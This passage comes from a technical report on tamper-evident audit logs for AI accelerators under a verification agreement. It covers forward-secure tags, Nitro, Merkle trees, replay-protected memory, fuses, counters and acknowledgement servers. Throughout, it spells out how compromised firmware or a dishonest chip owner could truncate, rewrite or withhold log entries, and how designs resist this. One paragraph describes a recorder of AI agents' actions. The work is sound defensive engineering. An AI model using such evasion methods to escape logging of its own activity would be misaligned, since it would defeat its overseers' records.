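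The expected length can also come from a source the intruder can't change, such as a monotonic counter or a number the Verifier has already received. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variant in which the logging machine commits in advance to the number of its final entry. That would be easy if the machine wrote entries hourly, but awkward if it wrote them at unpredictable times.

Their scheme for closing a log, in which the machine writes a final entry and then erases its key, offers another test. If the intruder in the example has cut the log down to two entries, the closing entry must be the third, and its tag must be made with k(3), which the machine no longer has. A Verifier could apply the same test at an inspection without closing the log, by having the chip add an entry that contains a fresh random number. A chip with k(4) can't add a valid third entry. Truncation therefore works only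 if the chip never has to write to that log again, for instance because the Prover claims the chip broke. The Verifier might reasonably ask to examine chips reported as broken, or limit how many the Prover can report.

### One running tag

The chip can also prevent truncation by not leaving old tags for an intruder to find. Instead of storing a tag for each entry, the firmware combines them into a single running tag, T:

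```
T(i) = T(i−1) XOR MAC(k(i), m(i))
```

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same string twice restores the original. The firmware keeps only the latest T and erases each tag after combining it into T.

In the example, the intruder finds T(3) but can't shorten the log to two entries. A log with two entries requires T(2), and the only way to get it is to cancel out the tag for entry 3, which requires k(3). Reordering entries also fails because each position has its own key. The intruder can still continue the log from T(3) with false entries.

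Ma and Tsudik use this approach. In one of their designs, the machine keeps two running tags that start from different secret keys. A semi-trusted auditor receives the starting key for one tag and can check the log without help. The other tag is for a fully trusted server, so the auditor can't deceive the server by altering the log. Rival governments could similarly each have their own running tag on an accelerator, and each could forge its own tag but not the other's.

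However, a running tag can only verify the log as a whole. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, the check fails, and the auditor can't tell which 999 entries are still good. A storage fault that loses an entry after the firmware has added it to the tag makes the check fail just as deliberate deletion would.

### Nitro's compromise

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that gives more precise results. Nitro runs on Linux servers and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. It keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy with the log.

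If a system saved its running tag unencrypted after entry 200, an intruder at entry 350 could delete the last 150 entries and present the saved tag as the current one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the earlier system KennyLoggings is vulnerable to this attack because it stores a readable tag with every entry. Another earlier system, QuickLog2, stores no intermediate tags, so it resists the attack, but an auditor can't tell where a log was changed.

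To encrypt the copies, Nitro keeps a second secret, the state S, as well as the current key. After each entry it uses S to derive three values, with a function F whose results look random to anyone who doesn't have S:

```
next state:  F(S, 0)
next key:    F(S, 1)
mask:        F(S, 2)      saved copy = T XOR mask
```

Nitro then overwrites the old state and key. An intruder who finds the current state and key can't recover an earlier mask, so the saved copies don't help the intruder truncate the log. The auditor has the starting values and can recompute every mask.

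Suppose Nitro saves a copy after every hundred entries, and an intruder who arrives after entry 350 changes entry 250. The auditor recomputes the copies from the log it receives. They match at entries 100 and 200 but not at 300, so the first 200 entries are genuine and the rest are in doubt. Saving copies more often leaves fewer entries in doubt but takes more space.

Zhao and colleagues define security as a game in which the attacker chooses a list of entries and the system tags them using secret starting values. The attacker then receives everything an intruder would find: the final tag, the current key and state, and an encrypted copy of each entry's tag. To win, the attacker must produce a log in which at least one original entry is different or missing, along with a final tag that the auditor accepts. Adding entries to the end doesn't count as a win, since any intruder with the current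 key can do that.

The attacker always wins this game against KennyLoggings, because they can shorten the log and supply the stored tag that matches the shortened version. For Nitro's scheme, Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of winning is at most the chance of breaking the underlying cryptographic functions plus the chance of guessing a tag. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a single guess has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of being correct.

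### Nitro's speed and its losses

A busy server can make so many system calls that the logging software slows it down or drops entries. Zhao and colleagues measured both problems on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, using seven demanding tasks such as simulating a mail server and compiling the Linux kernel. They repeated each experiment 30 times. The loggers they compared included eAudit, which is fast but has no cryptographic protection, and a version of eAudit to which they had added Nitro's tags.

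| System | Tags that expose changes | Entries lost across the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31 to 98 per cent |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 10 to 52 per cent |
| eAudit | No | 0 to 5 per cent |
| Nitro | Yes | 0 to 2 per cent |

QuickLog2 added 16 to 895 per cent to a task's processor time, and it often crashed the system in the mail-server test. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems on the demanding tasks and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as a web browser. Nitro's overhead was similar to or lower than eAudit's, even though eAudit doesn't compute tags.

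The cryptography accounts for only part of this. Adding Nitro's tags to eAudit multiplied its overhead by about 5.8 and its losses by about 35. Nitro avoids these increases by giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for one another, and by moving entries out of memory less often. It also shortens the entries from an average of 850 bytes in Linux's standard audit software to 24 in the mail-server test.

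The team also compared Nitro with NoDrop, which uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the log so that an intruder can't change it. Nitro's overhead was on average more than ten times lower. But NoDrop guarantees that it will lose no entries, which may justify its higher overhead where a missing entry matters as much as a false one.

In separate tests, the researchers replayed two known attacks and tampered with the resulting logs, repeating the experiments 20 times. Nitro detected the changes every time and identified the unmodified entries. These tests mainly confirm that the software follows the design, since the proof already covers such changes.

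The proof assumes that the intruder can't read the secrets in the operating system's memory before gaining root access (full administrative control), and can't recover a value once Nitro has overwritten it. Nitro also has to tag the entries that record the break-in before the intruder gets root access. Zhao and colleagues argue that Nitro has just enough time if the operating system computes the tag immediately, but not if it sends the entry to another program first.

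A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from effects such as timing, could break the first assumption. Nitro reduces this risk by keeping only about 1.2 kilobytes of keys and states for all 36 cores, whereas KennyLoggings prepares 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance.

### Signatures instead of a shared key

With any of the schemes above, a government that knows k(1) could fabricate a log in which its rival appears to break a treaty. Digital signatures avoid this because the government would have only the public key.

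The private key still has to change after every entry, or an intruder could use it to sign new versions of old ones. The chip can do this simply by generating a new pair of keys each time. It includes the next public key in the current entry, signs the entry with the current private key, and then erases that private key. Anyone with the first public key can verify the first entry, then use the public key in each entry to verify the next. This would be slow for a server that logs thousands of entries a second, but not for an accelerator that logs three or four a month.

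This method alone does not prevent truncation. Ma and Tsudik propose a version of the running tag made from signatures, which anyone can check and an intruder can't shorten. Its designer has to set the maximum number of key changes in advance. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) also presents log signature schemes that anyone can verify. They are designed for devices with limited resources, which makes them relevant to the small processors that manage an accelerator.

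### Merkle trees

An auditor who wants to check one old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash must also receive the entries or hashes in between. This is no burden for a single chip under Shavit's proposal, but a Prover might combine the logs of a large cluster, and a hundred thousand chips would produce about 3.65 million entries a year.

A Merkle tree lets the auditor check much less. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries:

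```
                    root = H(P || Q)
                   /                \
          P = H(a || b)          Q = H(c || d)
           /        \             /        \
       a = H(m1)  b = H(m2)   c = H(m3)  d = H(m4)
```

An auditor with the root can use an inclusion proof to check that entry 3 is in the log. It asks for m3, d and P, then computes c from m3, Q from c and d, and finally the root from P and Q. If the result matches the root it already has, entry 3 is in the log.

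Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a log with 80 million events. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that any event was in the log, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. For the 3.65 million accelerator entries, a proof would need 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

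Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a log has only grown since an auditor's earlier visit. Suppose the auditor has the roots from when the log had three entries and when it had seven. The keeper sends five hashes, covering entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor already has, the auditor knows, without reading the first three entries, that nobody has changed them. This consistency proof also stays small as the log grows.

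The two researchers designed their format for a log keeper that nobody trusts, even at the start. The keeper signs every new root and sends it to whoever submitted the entry, who passes it to the auditors. An auditor can then demand proofs at any time. In a data centre, the Prover could run such a log on its own servers, and each accelerator would submit its entries. Once an honest auditor had received a root covering an entry, the Prover couldn't alter or hide that entry, even with the help of the chip that submitted it.

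If no auditor has seen a root, compromised firmware that controls both the tree and an ordinary signing key can rebuild the tree and sign a new root, just as it could rebuild a plain hash chain. If an auditor last collected a root on day 30 and the break-in happens on day 40, that root doesn't protect the entries made in between. Keys that change after each entry would protect them, so the two methods work best together. Crosby and Wallach stress that every root needs some chance of an audit, because a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors also have to compare roots in case the keeper shows them different logs.

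A keeper can also add labels to the tree. If a label marks every entry that records a restart or firmware update, an auditor can get just those entries, with a proof that none are missing. Crosby and Wallach use similar labels to let the keeper delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

More recent systems combine these formats. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner record the actions of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. They link events in a hash chain, group them into Merkle trees and chain the trees' roots together. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests on simulated workloads, it detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked log without false alarms. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not try to guarantee that every action reaches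 the recorder. That limitation would be more serious for an accelerator log, because a Prover has most to gain by keeping a forbidden training run out of the log.

### From servers to accelerator firmware

The mathematical results apply to any machine that meets their assumptions. A proof that an intruder can't recover k(3) from k(4) doesn't depend on whether Linux or an accelerator's firmware computed the keys. Nitro also needs little storage, using 48 bytes per processor core for a key, its state and its tag. Its cryptographic function, Chaskey, was originally designed for 32-bit microcontrollers.

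Nitro's speed matters less for the log Shavit proposed, because a few dozen entries a year per accelerator will not overload any of these formats. It would matter if designers wanted to record every program a chip runs. Nitro's measurements don't show whether that would be practical, because they come from powerful server processors, while an accelerator's management processor is smaller and also handles other tasks.

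An attack on a Linux server involves system calls, so Nitro will often have tagged evidence of the break-in before the intruder takes control. If an intruder takes over an accelerator's firmware between two weight snapshots, the old log entries remain protected but don't show the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey expected machines to record attempts to breach their defences, and accepted that an unlogged attack would still leave an auditor unsure when the compromise began. An accelerator's firmware could similarly record restarts, updates, failed signature checks and changes to debug access, though some takeovers would still leave no trace.

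Nitro's assumption about secrets is also harder to justify when the adversary is the Prover. An outside intruder usually has to gain root access to a server first, but the Prover has physical access to the chip from the day it arrives. If the Prover extracts k(1) before the first entry, forward integrity protects none of the entries. Keeping the key on a separate security processor, as with an attestation key, would stop compromised logging firmware from copying it, but that processor would also have to replace the key after every tag.

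Power cuts create a problem that Nitro's tests did not cover. Nitro keeps its secrets in the server's working memory, which loses its contents at a restart. An accelerator's log has to continue across restarts, so the chip must keep its current key in non-volatile memory and update it there after each entry. If the power fails after the firmware stores entry 3 but before it replaces k(3), an intruder can still use the old key. If the firmware replaces the key first, a power cut can leave a permanent gap where entry 3 should be. The Prover controls the power, so it could cause such gaps deliberately and call them accidents.

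The firmware could reduce this risk by first saving the finished entry and its tag in a temporary area, and completing any interrupted update before the chip does other work. It must still erase the old key reliably, which is difficult because flash memory can retain remnants of overwritten data.

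## Storage that firmware cannot rewrite

A log format can show that someone changed or deleted an entry, but it can't restore the entry. The chip also needs to keep a few values, such as the latest hash and the number of entries, where an intruder can't replace them. The memory Shavit proposed, which only the firmware can write to, doesn't protect these values if the firmware is compromised. To protect old entries, the storage has to reject any change to them, even if the chip's own firmware requests it.

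| Storage | Who can write | What someone can undo | Capacity | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Any component with access | Everything | Gigabytes | Limited number of rewrites |
| Flash with a hardware lock | Any component with access, until the lock is set | Nothing if the lock is permanent; everything after a power cut if it is temporary | Gigabytes, but locked space is used up | One write per locked area |
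| Replay-protected memory block (RPMB) | Whoever holds the key | Everything, for the key holder | Megabytes | As for flash |
| One-time-programmable fuses | Any component that can blow them | Nothing, but unused bits can still change | Often very few spare bits | One change per bit |
| Monotonic counter | Any component that can increase it | Nothing | One number | Depends on whether it uses flash or fuses |
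| Separate logging processor | Only that processor | Nothing, unless the Verifier authorizes it | That of its own flash | As for flash |

### How much space a log needs

At Shavit's example rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip writes about 183 log entries in five years. Five years is a long working life for an accelerator (O'Gara and colleagues assume about three). A chip that adds an entry every hour, so that an auditor knows how many to expect, writes 43,800 in the same period.

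| What the chip stores over five years | Shavit's rate | Hourly entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 32 bytes | 5.9 kB | 1.4 MB |
| The same hashes, one in each 256-byte block | 47 kB | 11.2 MB |
| The same hashes in fuses | 46,848 fuses | 11.2 million fuses |
| Only the latest chain hash and a counter | 40 bytes | 40 bytes |

Shavit's snapshots happen at random times, so some chips will make more than 183 entries. Room for 250 entries would be enough for all but about one chip in a million. Adding a 32-byte authentication tag to each entry would double the space needed for the hashes, to 2.8 MB for an hourly log.

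Ordinary flash could hold any of these logs many times over. Capacity is a serious constraint only for the kinds of storage that are hardest to rewrite.

### Ordinary flash and write locks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. This raises a similar storage problem, because the chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, or its owner could use the same one indefinitely. Petrie notes that ordinary flash is usually easy to rewrite from outside the chip. If the chip signs its record, the owner can't edit it, but can still restore an old copy that has a valid signature.

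Some flash devices can lock an area against further writing. The SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* lists two such locks for memory cards, one permanent and one that lasts until the power goes off. The temporary lock is little use against a Prover, because the Prover controls the power. With the permanent lock, the firmware could write an entry and then lock the area holding it, so that firmware compromised later couldn't change the entry.

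However, a lock usually covers a much larger area than one 32-byte hash. If each lockable area were 1 MB, giving every entry its own area would take 183 MB at Shavit's rate, which is feasible, but about 44 GB with hourly entries. The firmware could instead fill each area with entries before locking it, but an intruder could change any entries not yet locked. An intruder could also lock all the empty areas to prevent further logging, so the chip should stop computing when it has no unlocked space left for log entries.

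### Replay-protected memory blocks

A replay-protected memory block, or RPMB, is a small part of a flash device that accepts writes only from a component with the right secret key. Phones and tablets commonly have one.

1. The manufacturer programs a key into the flash device and gives the same key to the component that will use the RPMB. On NVMe drives, a common type of solid-state drive, this is a one-time action, according to the NVMe Manual's *NVME-RPMB(1)*.
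2. To write, the component sends the data, the address and the device's current write count, with an authentication code computed from all of them and the key.
3. The device checks the code and the count. If both are correct, it stores the data and increases the count by one.
4. To read, the component sends a new random number. The device returns the data and that number with another authentication code.

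An attacker without the key can't resend an old write, because the count has since increased, and can't pass off an old reply as new, because it contains the wrong random number. But the device does not check whether a write overwrites existing data. After five log entries, compromised firmware with the key can therefore send a valid request that overwrites entry 2.

If the firmware changed entry 2 in a separate write, the write count would reveal it, because the device would have performed six writes for five entries. But the firmware can make the change while adding entry 6. An RPMB writes in blocks of 256 bytes, enough for eight hashes, so the firmware has to rewrite the block that contains the first five entries to add the sixth. It can change entry 2 in that same write, and the count still goes up by one, as it should.

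Giving each entry its own block makes this harder, but some devices accept several blocks in a single write, so an intruder might still alter an old entry while adding a new one. The Verifier would also have to read the count directly from the storage device, because compromised firmware with the key could forge the reply.

The key therefore needs to be in a separate component that accepts new entries from the firmware but has no command for replacing old ones. Universal Flash Storage (UFS), which many phones use, would suit this. Synopsys' *Maximizing UFS 4.0 Authentication with Advanced RPMB* (2022) explains that the Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) in UFS has several regions with different keys, so the firmware could use one region for its own data without being able to write to the log.

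Capacity would not be a problem. *RPMB (Replay Protected Memory Block)*, a set of engineer's reference notes from Chip Security Notes, lists a default size of 4 MB and a maximum of 16 MB on eMMC, another common type of flash. Either log fits in the default size if each block holds several hashes. An hourly log with one entry per block needs a larger RPMB.

### Weaknesses in practical RPMB systems

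OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for the isolated part of a processor that handles secrets. According to OP-TEE's *Secure storage*, the system can derive the RPMB key from a hardware secret each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key. But some chip vendors don't publish how to read that secret, and on those platforms OP-TEE instead uses a constant that other people could know.

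The documentation also warns against letting OP-TEE program the key automatically. OP-TEE would send the key unencrypted through the ordinary operating system, which belongs to the Prover on an accelerator's host. For an audit log, the manufacturer should program the key in the factory, or the Verifier could supervise the programming during a visit.

A secret key does not stop every attack by someone positioned between the trusted component and the storage. *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (Hatleback, 2020) describes a flaw that Sela and Mastenbrook found at the storage company Western Digital. An attacker with physical access can replay old failure messages and write commands. The trusted component may then treat a successful write as failed, or have an incorrect record of what the storage contains. The flaw affected products from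 Google, Intel and MediaTek.

In a log, this could duplicate an entry or replace a new entry with one the attacker had held back. The component should be able to detect the mismatch by reading each entry back with a new random number. It can't force a hostile host to pass its messages to the storage, so the chip would have to stop work until it received confirmation.

### Fuses and their unused bits

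Compromised firmware can tamper with a log entry stored in fuses. Blowing a fuse permanently changes a 0 to a 1, but the firmware can still blow any fuse in the entry that holds a 0.

```
entry as written          0101     two zeros
entry after tampering     0111     one zero
```

About half the bits in a hash are zeros, so compromised firmware could change about 128 bits of a 32-byte entry from 0 to 1. It couldn't turn the entry into the hash of innocuous weights, because that hash would need a 1 in every position where the original has a 1, and the chance of this is about one in 2^128. But it could turn the entry into a value that matches no weights, and the Prover could then claim that some fuses had failed.

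The best protection is a lock, often another fuse, that permanently disables writing to the entry. The chip should set the lock as soon as it has written and checked the entry.

If the hardware has no such lock, the chip can add a Berger code, a checksum that counts the zeros in the entry. The original entry above has two zeros, so its checksum is 10 in binary. After tampering, the entry has one zero and the checksum should be 01, but the attacker can't turn the first 1 back into a 0. The same is true of any entry, because blowing more fuses always lowers the count, and a binary number can't get lower unless at least one of its ones becomes a zero. The Verifier can therefore detect any such change, although the original entry may be lost. An ordinary checksum is less reliable because an attacker might find a change that only adds ones to both the entry and its checksum.

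The count takes nine bits for a 256-bit hash, so each entry would need 265 fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses, enough for a few entries at most. Fuses are better suited to storing a key, a lock or a small counter.

### Monotonic counters

A counter that can't go down makes it detectable if the Prover restores an old copy of the log. If the counter shows 183 and the log has 170 entries, 13 are missing. The counter has to keep its value without power, and O'Gara and colleagues compare several ways to do this.

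The simplest way to count is to blow one fuse for each step. At Shavit's rate, five years of entries would use about 183 fuses, which might just fit within Petrie's estimate. Hourly entries would need far too many. The chip could instead blow one fuse a month, or 60 in five years, and include the new count in its log. A copy of the log from an earlier month would then not match the fuses. But an intruder might still restore a copy made earlier in the same month, and compromised firmware could add a false entry with the current count unless the log's changing keys prevented it.

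Flash can store much larger counts, but frequent updates wear it out. To reduce wear, O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the current value in fast working memory and copying it to flash every hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough power to save it if the electricity fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could save the value at every increase, or round it up at each start so that the count might skip ahead but could never go back. They say these alternatives would not suit quantities that increase very quickly, such as an exact count of arithmetic operations. An audit log grows slowly enough for the chip to save every increase. Rounding up would suit a log less well, because even a chip with uncompromised firmware would then seem to have lost some entries.

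An audit log would cause only modest wear. Updating a counter every hour for five years takes 43,800 writes. Flash cells can fail after about a thousand to a hundred thousand rewrites, depending on the type, so the chip should spread the updates over several locations. It should also limit how often firmware can increase the counter, or an intruder could wear the memory out deliberately.

### Storing only a chain head and a counter

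If the log entries form a hash chain, the chip only has to keep the newest hash, called the chain head, and a counter in protected storage, because the chain head depends on every entry. A 32-byte chain head and an 8-byte counter take up 40 bytes however long the log becomes. The entries can go into ordinary flash or onto the Prover's disks.

OP-TEE can already do something similar, keeping its files in the ordinary file system, which it doesn't trust, and storing a hash of their state in the RPMB. Martin (2021) went further in a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, arguing that limiting password attempts, a typical use of the RPMB, requires no secure storage beyond an authenticated counter that can only increase.

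A chain head changes with every entry, so it needs rewritable memory rather than write-once fuses. But if compromised firmware can write any value to that memory, it can alter an earlier entry, recompute the chain and store the new head.

To prevent this, the component that guards the chain head must compute each new value itself. The firmware sends only the new entry, m, and the component replaces the head, c, with H(c || m) and increases the counter. A Trusted Platform Module updates its measurements in the same way, but those normally reset when the machine restarts, while a log's chain head must persist. Compromised firmware could still add false entries, but it could not remove or change one the component had already included.

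This arrangement preserves evidence of what the log contained, but the Prover can still delete the entries. The Verifier would then know that 183 entries existed but be unable to read them. Shavit compares his inspections to financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. The parties could agree to treat missing entries the same way. Honest Provers would then want several copies of each entry, because an ordinary disk failure could make them look guilty.

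For a log at Shavit's rate, saving 6 kB of protected space is hardly worth that risk, and a separate component with a little flash or an RPMB could keep every hash. Storing only the chain head makes more sense for hourly logs, or for existing chips with very little spare protected memory.

### HardLog, a separate audit device

Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) built and tested *HARDLOG*, a separate device that accepts new log entries but does not overwrite old ones. It was designed for company computers rather than accelerators. The prototype was a small commercial circuit board with its own processor and storage, connected by USB to the monitored computer.

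The device keeps an index of where the next entry goes, and this index can only increase unless an administrator resets it. The administrator can reset the index and delete old entries over an encrypted connection that ends inside the device, so the monitored computer relays the messages but can't forge them. When storage is nearly full, the device signals the computer to pause any programs whose actions need logging. A compromised computer could ignore the signal and keep sending entries, but the device would discard them rather than overwrite earlier ones.

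Sending entries one by one would have slowed the computer too much, because 512-byte messages over USB had about a fortieth of the throughput of 1 MB messages. Ahmad and colleagues therefore divided events into two groups. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, the computer waits until the device has received all the entries so far. It sends entries for other events, such as reading a file, in batches shortly afterwards.

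The maximum delay for these batches is 2t + c, where t is the longest time needed to send a full batch and receive confirmation, and c covers other interruptions. The formula doubles t because an entry that arrives just after one batch has started must wait for the next. The prototype kept this delay to 15 milliseconds even under heavy load. It slowed popular programs such as Firefox by an average of 6.3 per cent.

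Ahmad and colleagues compared the 15-millisecond wait with earlier systems that might lose the last ten seconds of entries, and with an attack that needed a few hundred milliseconds to alter a log. The protection depends on the attack taking longer than the wait, so an intruder who could alter the waiting entries in five milliseconds would still succeed.

An accelerator that logs a few entries a month, or even one an hour, could treat every entry as critical. The firmware would wait for the storage device to confirm each entry before letting the chip resume work, so the chip would not resume with unsaved entries that an intruder could change.

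The experiment is less informative about a hostile owner. Ahmad and colleagues assumed a remote attacker who could not compromise the device, and did not consider physical attacks. A Prover could unplug a USB device or cut the wires, so the logging processor should ideally be inside the accelerator. The researchers also expected the device to store only honest entries made before a break-in. It cannot check whether a hash came from the right weights, which would require a processor that monitors the workload.

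HardLog remains a research prototype, and Microsoft archived its code in August 2025. Building such a processor into accelerators would take much longer than connecting one by USB. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and that those chips might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

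### Protected storage on the H100

Petrie looked for a quicker solution in hardware that companies already owned. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 mentions rollback protection, which needs a secure place to store the minimum firmware version. Petrie concluded that the H100 must have some secure non-volatile memory, but he could not tell how much of it was free.

According to the brief, rollback protection comes from a controller called the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts. The CEC appears to be the external controller on some H100 boards. If so, the protected memory may be in that controller rather than in the GPU, and a log stored there would depend on the connection between the controller and the GPU.

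NVIDIA's later public documentation does not appear to make clear how much space is available. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* describes RPMB support for the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, but not for the related Orin NX and Orin Nano. It doesn't cover data-centre GPUs, so one NVIDIA product's features are a poor guide to another's.

Petrie proposes that a chip without suitable memory request permission from the regulator each time it starts, using a random number to prevent the owner from reusing an old reply. An accelerator could similarly request its latest chain head and entry count from the Verifier before starting work. The Verifier would then have to keep that record outside the chip.

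### Power cuts during a write

If the power fails while a chip is updating its chain head, the memory may contain a mix of the old and new values. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might time the failure to cause this. Ahmad and colleagues designed for the same danger. They estimated that their device would need about one second of backup power to finish writing, which a capacitor could supply.

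Careful ordering also keeps the old version intact if a write is interrupted. OP-TEE writes new data first and updates the table that points to it last. This relies on a guarantee in the eMMC standard that a device writes a single block either completely or not at all. The 40 bytes of a chain head and counter fit in one block. On memory without this guarantee, the chip can keep two copies with checksums and always overwrite the older one, so it still has the previous copy if a write fails.

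These methods protect old entries, but a Prover might want to keep a new one out of the log. It could notice that the firmware had frozen the chip for a snapshot and cut the power before the firmware recorded the hash. The chip should therefore increment a separate counter of attempted entries before it takes the snapshot. If the power then fails, the Verifier will see an attempt with no matching entry.

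The Prover could call this an accident, but real accidents like this would be very rare. Even if each entry took a full second, a chip that made 36 or 37 a year would spend only about one part in 860,000 of its time making them, so a random power cut would have that chance of interrupting one. A few such cases across a large cluster would be strong evidence of deliberate timing, unless the snapshots themselves were causing the chips to crash.

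### Clocks that firmware cannot set

A trustworthy timestamp on each entry would help the Verifier compare the log with other evidence, such as electricity use. Compromised firmware can falsify any timestamp it supplies, so a separate logging processor should timestamp each entry from its own clock.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that advances at a steady rate and is continuously corrected for temperature and pressure. An attacker might try to speed it up or slow it down by changing the temperature or pressure, or by interfering with the power supply. Small errors are less serious. A cheap quartz clock might be wrong by 20 parts per million, or about ten minutes a year, and the Verifier could correct it at each inspection.

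The clock has to keep running when the server is off, so it needs a battery. If the battery runs out, the logging processor should record that it has lost the time and wait for the Verifier to set it again. If it accepted a new date from the firmware, an intruder who controlled the firmware could drain the battery and then set the clock to any time.

Petrie proposes counting the accelerator's clock cycles to measure its use, and comparing several of its hardware clocks to detect tampering. If the firmware can't reset the count, the Verifier can use it to test a claim that the chip was switched off for half the year. The count wouldn't distinguish a busy chip from an idle one, because the clock runs in both.

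### Old keys left in flash

Log formats with changing keys depend on the chip destroying each old key, but flash can't replace a few bytes in place. It has to be erased a large block at a time. To wear the blocks evenly, the flash controller normally writes new data to a fresh page, marks the old page as unused and erases it later. This is called wear-levelling. A block may have hundreds of pages, so a single block could still hold all the keys from five years of logging at Shavit's rate.

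Ordinary firmware usually can't read these unused pages. An attacker who controlled the flash controller or read the memory chip directly might recover an old key from them and use it to forge entries from before the compromise. If the keys are in a separate flash chip, a Prover could get an old key without these remnants by regularly copying the whole chip and later restoring a copy that contains the key.

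Encrypting the keys with a fixed secret doesn't solve the problem, because an accelerator could decrypt the restored copy just as it decrypted the original. The root of trust could instead derive a different encryption key for each value of a monotonic counter:

```
storage key = KDF(unique device secret, counter)
```

When the counter moves from 3 to 4, the chip encrypts the new log key with the storage key for 4. The root of trust will no longer derive the storage key for 3, so any remnant or copy of a log key encrypted with it is unreadable. The chip still has to erase the storage key from its working memory, which is much easier to overwrite reliably than flash.

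If a separate processor stores the log and never replaces old entries, destroying old keys matters less, because an intruder who has one still cannot overwrite the stored record. Changing the keys over time is then a second defence in case someone compromises the logging processor too.

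## Keeping a second record outside the accelerator

Storage that rejects changes is still inside the Prover's building. If the Prover destroys an accelerator or claims to have lost it, the Verifier can no longer read its log. A copy kept elsewhere would survive, and the Verifier could compare it with the accelerator's own log. The accelerator's firmware can send this copy to a server, or separate hardware can make its own record.

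### Sending each entry to a server

In the server version of his scheme, Shavit has the chip wait for an acknowledgement of each entry. He doesn't specify the messages, but a workable protocol might run as follows:

1. The firmware adds the chip's identity and the number of the entry to the snapshot's hash.
2. The chip signs all of this and sends it through the Prover's network.
3. The server checks the signature and makes sure that the number follows the last one from that chip.
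4. It stores the entry with the time of arrival, so the Verifier doesn't have to rely on the chip's clock.
5. It signs an acknowledgement containing the same hash and number.
6. The chip checks the acknowledgement and resumes work.

The acknowledgement passes through the Prover's equipment, so it needs a signature. Without one, the Prover could discard the entry and send the chip a false acknowledgement. The hash and number prevent the Prover from reusing an old acknowledgement.

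Suppose a chip has sent five log entries to an outside server when an intruder takes over its firmware. The intruder can erase the chip's copies but not the server's, and the server won't accept a new version of entry 3. Log formats with changing keys can only reveal that someone deleted an entry, whereas the server still has it. The Prover keeps the full weight snapshots, however, so the Verifier still needs the Prover's cooperation to interpret the hashes.

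The server can't recover an entry that the firmware never made, or detect that a hash came from the wrong weights. Compromised firmware can also continue without waiting for the required acknowledgement. Hardware outside the firmware's control could enforce the wait, but it would need a way to detect that an entry was due.

### Outages and isolated data centres

Waiting for acknowledgements barely slows training while the connection works. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, a cluster of 10,000 chips makes 1,000 entries a day, or one every 86 seconds. If the whole cluster waits a tenth of a second for each acknowledgement, training loses about 100 seconds a day, or 0.1 per cent.

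If the server fails, the next chip to take a snapshot will stop, probably within a couple of minutes, and the chips working with it will soon have to stop too. An hour's outage could therefore halt the whole cluster for almost an hour. A government running the server could also halt a rival's training by withholding acknowledgements, and an intruder could do the same by cutting the connection.

The chip could instead keep working and store unsent entries until the connection returns. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for workload certificates, in which chips lose some functions if they don't receive confirmation within an expected time. A limit of one day would let chips keep working through many outages. Until the connection returns, unsent entries have only the chip's own protections, and the Prover can cause an outage at any time. But few entries would be at risk on any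 one chip. At Shavit's rate, about 90 per cent of chips would make no entry during a one-day outage, and fewer than one in 200 would make more than one.

For data centres with no connection to outside networks, Shavit recommends on-chip storage, but the Verifier could also install a server inside the building and collect its records during inspections. The Verifier would have to protect this server from the Prover, but that may be easier than protecting thousands of accelerators. A one-way link to a distant server wouldn't be enough by itself, because the distant server couldn't send acknowledgements back. The local server could acknowledge each entry and then forward it over the one-way link.

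### Witnesses against a dishonest server

The Prover and other governments in the agreement may not trust the server's operator. A dishonest operator can't forge entries without the chips' private keys, but it can deny receiving an entry to make the Prover look guilty. An operator helping the Prover could acknowledge an incriminating entry and then delete it.

The signed acknowledgements protect an honest Prover, who can keep them as receipts. To guard against secret deletion, the chip could send each entry to several independent servers. Suppose there are five servers and the chip resumes after any three acknowledge the entry. At least three servers would then have to be dishonest to hide the entry, and three would have to withhold their acknowledgements to halt the chip. If the chip waited for four acknowledgements, it would take at least four dishonest servers to hide an entry, but only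 two servers withholding acknowledgements to halt the chip.

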